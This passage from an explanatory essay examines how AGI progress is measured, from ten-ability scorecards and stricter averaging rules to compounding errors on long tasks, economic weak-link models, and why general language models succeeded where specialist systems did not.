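| Eight abilities at 90, two at 10 | 74 | 58 | 35 | 10 |
| The strong eight rise to 100 | 82 | 63 | 36 | 10 |
| The weak two rise to 50 | 82 | 80 | 78 | 50 |

The last two rows show equal gains when the scores are added up. But perfecting eight abilities barely raises the harmonic mean, while bringing two bad ones up to mediocre more than doubles it.

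### Ten abilities on one scale

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from about a century of mental test data, and gives each a tenth of the total score.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
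|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Working memory lets a person hold information in mind and rearrange it, for example to reverse a short list of digits. Tests of memory storage require recalling things such as an address from earlier in the day or the plot of a film from last weekend. Neither model scored any points on these. For retrieval, both earned four of the six points for producing ideas and names quickly, but none of the four points for accuracy, because they often made things up.

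No ability can earn more than ten points, however far a machine exceeds an educated adult. A pocket calculator would get one point for quick sums and perhaps another for arithmetic, although that test includes word problems. Even if it were a million times faster than any clerk, it would still be at least 98 points short of the full 100. So most of the earlier wins at single functions add little to the total, even on a scale that simply sums the scores.

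People grade the tasks by hand, and the equal weights are a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Adding up the scores also fits poorly with their comparison of a mind to an engine whose weakest component limits its power. They warn that a system could total 90 per cent with a zero for memory storage and still be crippled by amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

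A system passes only if it scores 100 per cent on every ability. Its overall score is then 100 whether the combining rule is the arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean or the minimum, so the choice of rule affects only how far a system seems from passing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the 2025 models fail this definition because it requires parity across the whole profile.

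A strong function can also hide a missing one, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "capability contortion". Users who want a model to remember a project paste all of it into the context window, the text the model can take in at once. A large working memory then substitutes for long-term storage, but this takes a lot of computation, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. Similarly, a model that invents facts can search the web. This corrects some errors but makes it harder to notice that the model keeps no record of its own experience.

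It isn't always clear whether a workaround removes a weakness or only hides it. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, a harness that kept and summarised GPT-6 Astra's past reasoning brought the model close to a perfect score. The summaries worked as a memory for those games, but they might still be useless for recognising a customer after six months.

### Rescoring the same profile

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) applied the generalised mean to the same ten abilities, each now marked out of 100, to stop strengths from cancelling out severe weaknesses. Fourati averaged the results over all exponents from 1 to −1.

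| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 58 |
| Exponent of 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Average over exponents from 1 to −1 | 7 | 24 |

(The 58 should be 57, going by the ten scores.) GPT-5's strict geometric mean would also be zero, because it scored zero for memory storage. Fourati gets 16 by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on the number chosen. Replacing the zero with 1 out of 100 would give 39.

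Fourati also imagined a successor with a score of 30 for memory storage and GPT-5's other scores. Its arithmetic mean would be three points higher, but its geometric mean would jump to about 54. More than half of that jump comes from the storage score rising above zero at all, where the formula is most sensitive and the measurement is least informative, so the jump is weaker evidence than it seems for the value of repairing a bottleneck.

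The stricter rules also fit poorly with how people used these models. Under the harmonic mean, GPT-5 and a pocket calculator both score zero, yet GPT-5 could write a working program or explain a contract. Fourati agrees that the harmonic mean is too harsh and prefers the averaged figure of 24, partly because it is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2 (about 10 or 18 per cent, depending on the version). This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of adult ability are different quantities, and models have since passed 90 per cent on those puzzles.

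More fundamentally, scores under strict rules depend on how finely the examiner divides the mind. When Fourati applied the geometric mean within each ability as well, GPT-5's hearing score fell from 60 to nearly zero, because it had scored zero on rhythm, music and picking out speech sounds. Its reasoning score fell from 70 to 19, or to 5 if every subskill counted equally. Anyone who wants a low score can get one by listing narrower skills until the system scores zero on one of them, and most people could be given low scores in the same way.

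Hendrycks and colleagues scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, both old models by late 2026. Fourati later scored GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but on 17 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and long documents. Models with similar averages on these benchmarks again diverged under the stricter rules. Since the benchmarks do not cover the ten abilities, the results do not show how far any of the four had moved beyond GPT-5's score of 57.

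### A profile without a total

In March 2026, a team at Google DeepMind proposed another list of ten abilities and chose not to combine them into a single score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists eight building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two abilities, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

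Under the proposal, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests as the machine, under the same conditions. The tests would be private, and outsiders would check them. For each faculty, the examiners would report what share of the people the machine outperformed. The paper profiles only invented systems and gives no scores for any real model.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. This is milder than the minimum rule, under which the weakness would limit every task.

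They also write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. That doesn't follow, because the half it beats at memory need not be the half it beats at reasoning. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a system just above every median would beat only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) at all ten. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the real share would be larger, but still less than half.

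Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search as a way to hide bad memory, but the DeepMind team would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They reason that developers often don't disclose how the components fit together, and that a score for the model alone would not predict the performance customers get. They accept the awkward consequence that a model appears more intelligent when someone gives it a better harness.

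### A hundred steps in a row

Probabilities also multiply across the steps of a job. If a job has *n* steps that must all be right, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A worker who gets 99 per cent of steps right finishes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time. A worker who gets 99.9 per cent right does so about 90 per cent of the time.

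The length of job that a system can finish with probability *s* is therefore

ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*).

A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step job without error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 per cent extends that to 693 steps. A benchmark made of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the system could now manage jobs ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that this is why short tests can make progress look slow.

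One test of this effect uses a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest of the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the first step was no harder for the smaller models.

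At a constant 99 per cent accuracy, Qwen3-32B would have lasted about 69 turns, so its accuracy must have fallen along the way. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the model's own mistakes were causing more mistakes. They varied the share of errors in its record of earlier answers, and the more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they too did worse when it contained some.

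Models that reason before answering did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let them do many more additions in a single turn. The researchers looked for the largest number that each model could handle with at least 80 per cent success:

| Model (2025) | Additions in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
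| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one mistake in 10,000 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540. On a test of single additions, both would score above 99.8 per cent and look equally good. All these models now have successors, and a few lines of ordinary code would do the same sums without error.

### Are the errors independent?

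Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried the same idea on more realistic work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used results from METR, a research organisation that had tested models on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed people on the same tasks. Ord proposed that an AI agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of work, where a minute means a minute of a person's time. If *h* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

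2^(−*t*/*h*).

The length *h* works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of completing it, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent chance of completing 59-minute tasks. From this, the formula predicts an 80 per cent chance on 19-minute tasks, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. The formula predicts 99 per cent reliability only on tasks shorter than a minute.

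People fitted the curve less well. They succeeded half the time on tasks of about an hour and a half, so the formula predicts 6 per cent success on 12-hour tasks, but they achieved more than 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

Ord dropped the constant failure rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second number, *k*, to the formula:

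2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

When *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant. When it is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference is large for tasks much shorter or longer than *h*:

| Length of task | Constant rate | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of *h* | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| *h* | 50% | 50% | 50% |
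| Twice *h* | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times *h* | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

So simple compounding underestimates success on long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. Estimates for very high reliability remain poor. For 99 per cent success, another curve that fits the data about equally well gives a task length 20 times longer.

However, a falling curve doesn't prove that agents get safer as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 99 per cent chance of getting through each hour, and half are hard, with a 50 per cent chance. Agents will complete 74.5 per cent of one-hour tasks. If the overall failure rate were constant, they would complete 55.5 per cent of two-hour tasks, but they complete 61.5 per cent, because most of the tasks still going after the first hour are easy. The failure rate seems to fall in the second hour even though it is constant within each task. Zhao (2026),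 in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

Zhao then ran four experiments with two freely available reasoning models, on a task whose steps a program could check. When a job was twice as long, the models did worse even on the same opening steps, before they could have made any extra mistakes. The longer lists in the longer jobs seemed to account for the largest part of the effect on both models. A long job can therefore be harder than a series of short ones, because the system has more to keep track of from the start.

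Errors do less harm when an agent can correct them. If an agent gets one step in 100 wrong but notices and corrects nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage. Its chance of getting through 100 steps without a lasting error rises from 37 to 90 per cent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found signs of progress in correcting errors in a small sample of failed attempts. GPT-4 often repeated an action that hadn't worked, whereas later models were much better at trying something else. The later models still struggled when they got no feedback from the environment on whether they were on course.

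A programmer's tests reveal many errors within seconds, but a mistake in a company's strategy may not show for a year. In work like strategy, noticing errors could be the bottleneck, however accurate the individual steps are.

### O-rings and weak links

Economists had studied the same problem in factories. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) modelled a product as the result of many tasks, where a mistake in any one can spoil the rest. The theory is named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and it assumes that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker (encyclopedia entry, *O-Ring Theory*).

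Suppose a product needs two workers and its value is their success rates multiplied together. Raising one worker's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.09 to that value if the other worker succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but only 0.05 if the other succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If mental functions combine in this way, the same improvement to one function is worth little while the others are bad and much more once they are good. That would help explain how fast arithmetic or edge detection could look like a dead end for decades and later turn out to be useful.

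Bottlenecks also shift when people respond to them. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which the qualities of the tasks multiply and the worker divides a fixed amount of time among them. A lawyer with eight hours for four tasks can give each two hours. If a machine takes over two of the tasks, she can spend four hours on each of the others and do them better. Her income may even rise, because good work on the remaining tasks makes the machine's output more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that counting how many of a job's tasks AI can do will overstate how many people it displaces.

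Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that the gains also depend on whether the steps that AI can do are next to one another. If AI can do five consecutive steps out of ten, a person can hand them over as a block, but if it can do only every other step, the work has to go back and forth between them.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to whole economies. They model output as a generalised mean of the amounts of many different tasks, with exponent (σ − 1)/σ. Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set σ at 0.3, which makes the exponent about −2.3. Low scores pull this mean down further than they pull down the harmonic mean, so the system with eight scores of 90 and two of 10 would get about 20.

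With ten equally important tasks and unlimited machine output on some of them, the formula gives the following growth in output, provided that the people whom the machines replace move to the remaining tasks:

| Tasks that machines do without limit | Output compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.16 times |
| 5 of 10 | 2.7 times |
| 9 of 10 | 27 times |
| 10 of 10 | no limit |

An infinitely fast calculator gives a gain of 16 per cent here. Most of the total gain comes with the last few tasks, much as in Goertzel and Wigmore's ten-component example, but the early steps also contribute.

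Some of the evidence for a low σ comes from computers. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. As with ENIAC, a person still has to decide which calculation to run. The share of American business income that goes to computers and other information technology rose to 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

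Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, about 87 per cent of the growth in American business productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. This supports the view that extending machines to more tasks matters more than improving them at the old ones. The estimate is uncertain, because the paper is a preliminary draft, the value of σ is an assumption based on studies of machines and labour in general, and the researchers asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industry had automated and when. The paper also doesn't measure how memory combines with reasoning inside a single system.

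Critics of the economists can accept that weak links exist and still expect them to disappear quickly. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts annual growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, because more automation will have happened by then.

### When one function can stand in for another

A single exponent can't describe every task. People with poor memories keep diaries, and deaf people read lips or captions. In Jones and Tonetti's model, one task can't easily replace another, but a machine can fully replace a person within a task. Whether two functions seem to depend on each other or to be substitutes can therefore depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of a task. Remembering a booking and looking it up are separate functions, but a hotel guest needs only one of them to work.

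Substitution also changes over time. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses one fixed number for how well AI and human labour can replace each other, though its documentation says that real patterns of substitution are probably much richer and will change. For example, a language model without web search had to rely on its memory for facts. Adding search made a poor memory less of a handicap, but it also made it more important for the model to judge which pages to trust.

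Tasks also differ in which abilities they need. If we apply the harshest rule, the minimum, to each task separately, the system with eight strong abilities and two weak ones does well only on tasks that need neither weak one. A task that needs two abilities, chosen at random, avoids both weak ones 62 per cent of the time. The figure falls to 47 per cent for three abilities and 22 per cent for five. The same system can therefore be useful for short, simple requests but hopeless in a job where most tasks need half the abilities. In practice, the abilities a task needs aren't random. Long-term memory probably matters in more jobs than musical rhythm does, so a zero for storage should hold a system back more than a zero for rhythm.

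This makes the bottleneck explanation more plausible for recent models than for the older machines. GPT-5 got more than half marks on five of the ten abilities and none for memory storage, so it had strengths that a weak function could hold back. Deep Blue would score close to zero on all ten, and the databases and image filters of its time would do little better. No single weak function held these machines back, because they lacked nearly all of the abilities. Giving Deep Blue a camera or a long-term memory would not have made it useful for anything except chess.

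## Why did one general learner succeed where assembled specialists had not?

Language models acquired many abilities that Deep Blue lacked, and no one built each ability separately. They learned to read, translate, program and do some arithmetic by training on one task, predicting text.

### Predicting the next word

Developers split a huge amount of writing into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feed the network the beginning of a passage. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the token that actually comes next had probability *p*, the penalty is −log₂ *p*, which is 1 for a probability of a half, 3 for an eighth and 0 for certainty. The training program then changes each adjustable value slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

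A network needs different abilities to predict different passages. To finish "The capital of Peru is", it needs a fact. To finish "Tom lent Maria his umbrella, so when it rained he", it needs to keep track of who has the umbrella. It needs division to work out how many 40-seat buses will carry 130 pupils. The network can't store a separate answer for every possible passage, so training favours anything that improves predictions in many kinds of text at once. For example, keeping track of who has what helps with novels, court reports and emails. The designers of an edge filter, by contrast, had no reason to make it useful for anything except finding edges.

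The web is also full of phrase books, quizzes and lists in which every entry follows the same pattern. To predict the next entry, a network has to work out the pattern. This is probably why a user can select a task by typing a few examples into the prompt, as GPT-3's users did with English words and their French translations.

Developers then train the model to imitate good responses to instructions, so that it can follow a plain request without examples. They also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts, a program checks the results, and training makes the model more likely to produce what it wrote in the successful ones.

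### GPT-3's arithmetic

GPT-3 was nearly the reverse of a calculator, useful for many things but bad at sums. These are its percentages of correct answers, from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022):

| | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, no examples | 76.9 | 34.2 | 4.0 | 0.65 |
| Addition, with examples | 100 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 9.3 |
| Subtraction, no examples | 58.0 | 48.3 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
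| Subtraction, with examples | 98.9 | 94.2 | 26.8 | 9.9 |

Even when given examples, GPT-3 multiplied two-digit numbers correctly only 29.2 per cent of the time. Yet the same network, without retraining, scored 86.4 per cent at predicting the last word of a passage, where the best specialised system had scored 68.0 per cent. It also beat the best specialised system on a trivia test, with 71.2 per cent against 68.0 per cent, but did worse on a set of real search-engine questions, with 29.9 per cent against 44.5 per cent.

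GPT-3 had 175 billion adjustable values and did roughly 350 billion multiplications and additions to produce each token. Its chips did these correctly, but the model still got four-digit sums wrong three times out of four. It could not use the chips' arithmetic to add the numbers it was given, just as a child learning to count cannot use the chemistry of her neurons.

The decline with length probably comes from the text the network learned from. There are only 8,100 ways to pair two two-digit numbers, and the web may well contain most of those sums. With five-digit numbers there are 8.1 billion pairs, so the network has to learn a method that works for all of them, but mistakes on these sums add little to its training error because they seldom come up.

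Showing the network a handful of example sums raised its score on three-digit addition from 34 to 80 per cent without changing the network itself. So few examples can hardly have taught it to carry, so it must already have had much of the ability, and the examples made clear what the user wanted.

### Getting the arithmetic back

More training on text was enough for language models to get short sums right. Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with about a twentieth as many adjustable values as GPT-3, got 100 per cent of simple additions right in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), with no special training in arithmetic.

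Multiplication was harder because a model does a limited amount of work for each token. To multiply 47,323 by 19,223 on paper, a person works out 25 products of single digits and then adds them up with carries. A model that answers at once has to get the first digit of the answer right before it has written down any of these steps. If it writes them out, it can read each result back and use it in the next step.

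*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares the same models with more and less reasoning. An answer counted as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right. GPT-5's scores were:

| | Minimal reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% |

An experiment in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) suggests how models come to write out the steps. The researchers trained networks on multiplication problems, only some of which showed the working. When 10 or 25 per cent did, the networks' most likely response was a short, wrong answer, and their accuracy was close to zero. But when the researchers sampled responses at random, some networks were right about as often as working had appeared in the training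 data. Reinforcement learning then made the long, correct responses the usual ones, and accuracy rose to 100 per cent.

Models can also call a calculator or run code. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had several leading models from 2024 and 2025 add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. All of them became less accurate as the numbers grew, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could write and run short programs. It still made mistakes when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result. A language model with a tool can both choose the calculation, which people had to do for ENIAC, and carry it out.

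By late 2026 the best models seldom needed a tool for sums of ordinary length. On 31 October, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 problems to solve by reasoning alone. These were the top three:

| Model | Products, 2 to 20 digits | Sums, 10 to 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 120 of 120 | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
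| Claude Opus 5.5 | 120 of 120 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 120 of 120 | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

Few people could add a pair of thousand-digit numbers without a mistake, but any computer can. Most of Gemini's errors on the longest sums came from running out of room to write. The other two models' wrong answers looked just like their right ones.

Language models are still weak at arithmetic when they cannot write out the steps. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), even the leading models cannot multiply five-digit numbers when they have to answer at once. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models in this way on numbers of at most four digits, and the models got between 25 and 61 per cent of the products right.

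### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offered an answer in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), published the year before GPT-3. He argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and eventually a general method that can use far more computing power overtakes them. He identifies search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power.

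His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In a speech contest in the 1970s, programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. In vision, researchers once wrote programs to detect edges and simple solid shapes, but modern networks have replaced nearly all of those methods with learning.

Sutton's argument explains why learned systems beat hand-built ones at the same task, but not why one system can do many tasks. A general method applied to one game still produces a specialist. Deep Blue, which Sutton counts as a victory for search, could only play chess, and KataGo, which owes its strength to learning, can only play Go.

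The training data could also explain this success. Few requests are entirely new to a model that has trained on text about nearly everything. On this view, language models generalise no better than older networks, but they seldom have to generalise very far. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by keeping the method the same and changing the training data.

### Gato

DeepMind came close to this experiment with Gato, a network of 1.18 billion adjustable values described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). Gato played Atari video games, captioned photographs, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Its designers converted words, images, button presses and joint movements into tokens and trained Gato to predict the next one, mostly from recordings of expert programs. Gato reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 simulated control tasks.

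Training on many kinds of task did not make Gato better at each one. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design and size trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44. At that size, learning other tasks seems to have used capacity that the Atari-only network could use for games. Larger versions of Gato did better than smaller ones after the same amount of training, as Sutton would expect.

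The researchers also held back four tasks to test transfer, meaning whether practice at one thing helps with another. They trained versions of a smaller Gato on everything else, on related control tasks only, or on text and images only, and left another version untrained. They then gave each version a limited number of demonstrations of each held-back task.

| New task | Effect of earlier training |
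|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All the data worked best; text and images alone gave no benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | All the data worked best; text and images alone did harm |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Text and images alone helped; related tasks alone were already enough |
| Boxing on Atari | No earlier training helped |

Captioned photographs may have helped in the apple world because it looks fairly natural. Nothing helped with boxing, and the researchers suspected this was because the game looks so unlike the rest of the data. Earlier practice helped most when the new task resembled something in the data, which fits the explanation based on breadth of data.

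Earlier training could help a great deal when a new task closely resembled an old one. Every recording of block stacking in Gato's original training data showed a red block going onto a blue one. After further training on 500 demonstrations of putting a blue block on a green one, Gato succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts with a real robot arm, while a network trained only on those demonstrations succeeded in 0.5 per cent.

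Gato also couldn't learn a new task from examples in its prompt, the ability that made GPT-3 so flexible. A recorded demonstration took up too many tokens to fit, so the researchers had to retrain Gato for each new task.

Later robot systems did better. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a successor for robot arms that improved by learning from its own practice attempts, and carried more of what it learned from one task to another. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a language model that could already handle images and was then trained to move robots, play games and operate software. The model beat other generalists on many tests and beat or nearly matched some specialists. In simulated rooms it had never seen, it picked up objects 83 per cent of the time, more often than a program that could read the simulator's exact state.

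### Text as a common format

Starting from a language model may have helped because language gives different functions a common way to exchange information. Each of Watson's scoring methods could output only a number. A language model can read a search result, an error message or its own notes as text, just as it reads a user's question, so adding a tool doesn't require a new kind of interface. This would also explain why a model played the ARC-AGI-3 games so much better when software preserved its reasoning.

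If abilities share a format inside the network, training in one subject should help with others without new data about them. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested this by training two copies of a free model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate complete solutions by a larger model, while the other wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for correct answers through reinforcement learning. In the table, "other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medical questions, and "less reasoning" covers tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

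| Average score | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Less reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitating solutions | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

A lack of new cases can't by itself explain why the second copy improved at things its new training never mentioned. But the imitating copy also learned from text, and its scores on the last group fell by more than half, so a common format is evidently not enough to guarantee transfer. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had changed the network's internal activity much less than imitation had, so it probably overwrote less.

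Some of the improvement may not be new ability. On the planning test, the original model scored 10.7 and both trained copies scored above 65. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught either copy that much about planning. The copies may just have learned to work through a question and give an answer in the required form, using what they already knew from their original, much broader training.

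Studies of training on computer code find weaker effects. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared four versions of each of 14 models, one with no extra training and three trained further on code, ordinary language or an equal mixture of the two. One of the two versions trained further on code or the mixture came first on 64 per cent of the language tasks, compared with the 50 per cent expected if all four versions were equally good.

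*The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that models with more code in their original training did worse on questions about the physical world, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.77 on two tests, and somewhat better on social reasoning. This is weak evidence, because the correlations come from only three mixtures, with 25, 35 and 45 per cent code. A larger share of code also leaves less room for other text. To separate the two effects, researchers have to add code while keeping the amount of ordinary language fixed, as one of the designs in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) does. If physical reasoning suffers because the model has read fewer descriptions of physical things, that is further evidence that breadth of data matters.

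### Hardware

Computers may also have been too slow for anyone to build a general learner much earlier, whatever their ideas. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. At Deep Blue's speed of 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, that would have taken 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 3,000 years, even if its hardware could have done the training as efficiently as modern chips. This is a strong reason why there was no GPT-3 in 1997, and Sutton attributes his lesson ultimately to the falling price of computing.

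But Soar on a modern chip would only apply the same hand-written rules faster. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a two-layer network that failed completely at multiplication under standard training. When the researchers added one extra training signal, the same network reached 99 per cent accuracy.

The explanations overlap, and no experiment has separated them cleanly at the scale of today's largest models. I think breadth of data best explains why these models are general when Deep Blue and KataGo were not.

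 Computing power determined when anyone could train them, and text gave users and tools a simple way to direct them.

### Marcus and LeCun

Some critics think a learner of this kind still lacks parts that more text and computing won't supply. In *Math is hard* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used multiplication as the example. He discussed a model that had trained on 50 million arithmetic records and still made many mistakes, and concluded that no amount of data would give such models a true understanding of multiplication. Three years later, the three best models in Mohsenvand's test got all 360 of their products right. Marcus had a point about data, since much of the improvement came from written reasoning rather than more arithmetic examples.

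Marcus argues that a system can't reason reliably unless it maintains models of the world, and that general AI will almost certainly require different algorithms to work well together. A language model that calls a calculator is an example of different algorithms working together. But the model learned when to call the calculator and what to do with the result, so engineers did not have to design a separate connection for every problem.

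Yann LeCun's best-known objection is that small errors compound from token to token, so a long answer is likely to go wrong. Bie and colleagues found that many of the carrying mistakes in their tests behaved like independent errors. The 2026 scores are harder to reconcile with his objection. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by the school method takes 400 products of single digits, before any addition. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per product, a model would get the whole answer right 67 per cent of the time, and would have about one chance in 3,000 of getting 20 out of 20. All three leading models got 20 out of 20, so either their error rate per step is far below 0.1 per cent or they catch their mistakes.

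LeCun also argues that text alone can't teach a machine how the physical world works. Models have done better than that suggests, at least in small artificial worlds. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote working simulators for nine of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Models are weaker at visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, tested models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. The team had kept only questions that at least one model from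 earlier in the year got wrong, so models fail more often on this test than on easy questions in general.

The critics have a stronger case about continual learning, which means learning new skills and knowledge during use without losing old ones. A language model's adjustable values normally stay fixed after training. Notes and summaries can preserve information for later use, but they don't change the network, and changing it is risky.

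Mohsenvand's own system is an example. It trains a very small language model to do one step of written arithmetic at a time, looking at only three cells of a worksheet, while ordinary software moves the view along. Only 2,446 views can occur, so Mohsenvand could check every one and prove that the model's steps are correct for numbers of any length. But an early version of this training cut the model's score at following instructions by 16.4 points. Mohsenvand added a switch that turns off the arithmetic training and restores the original model exactly. A later version learned when to use the worksheet. On school word problems not used during development, it scored 49.1 per cent, against 54.9 for the original model. It did worse even on problems where it used the worksheet, because it had become worse at working out what to calculate.

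## When does a high score on one test predict the others?

Mohsenvand's early training made a small language model's arithmetic score a misleading guide to its other abilities. Arithmetic scores are a better guide in people. A child who does well at arithmetic will probably also be above average at vocabulary, memory and puzzles.

### Correlated abilities in people

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if high scores on one go with low scores on the other. Across a wide range of mental tests, the average correlation in people is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language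 models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). Researchers have found the same pattern in many cultures and in dogs, deer and orangutans.

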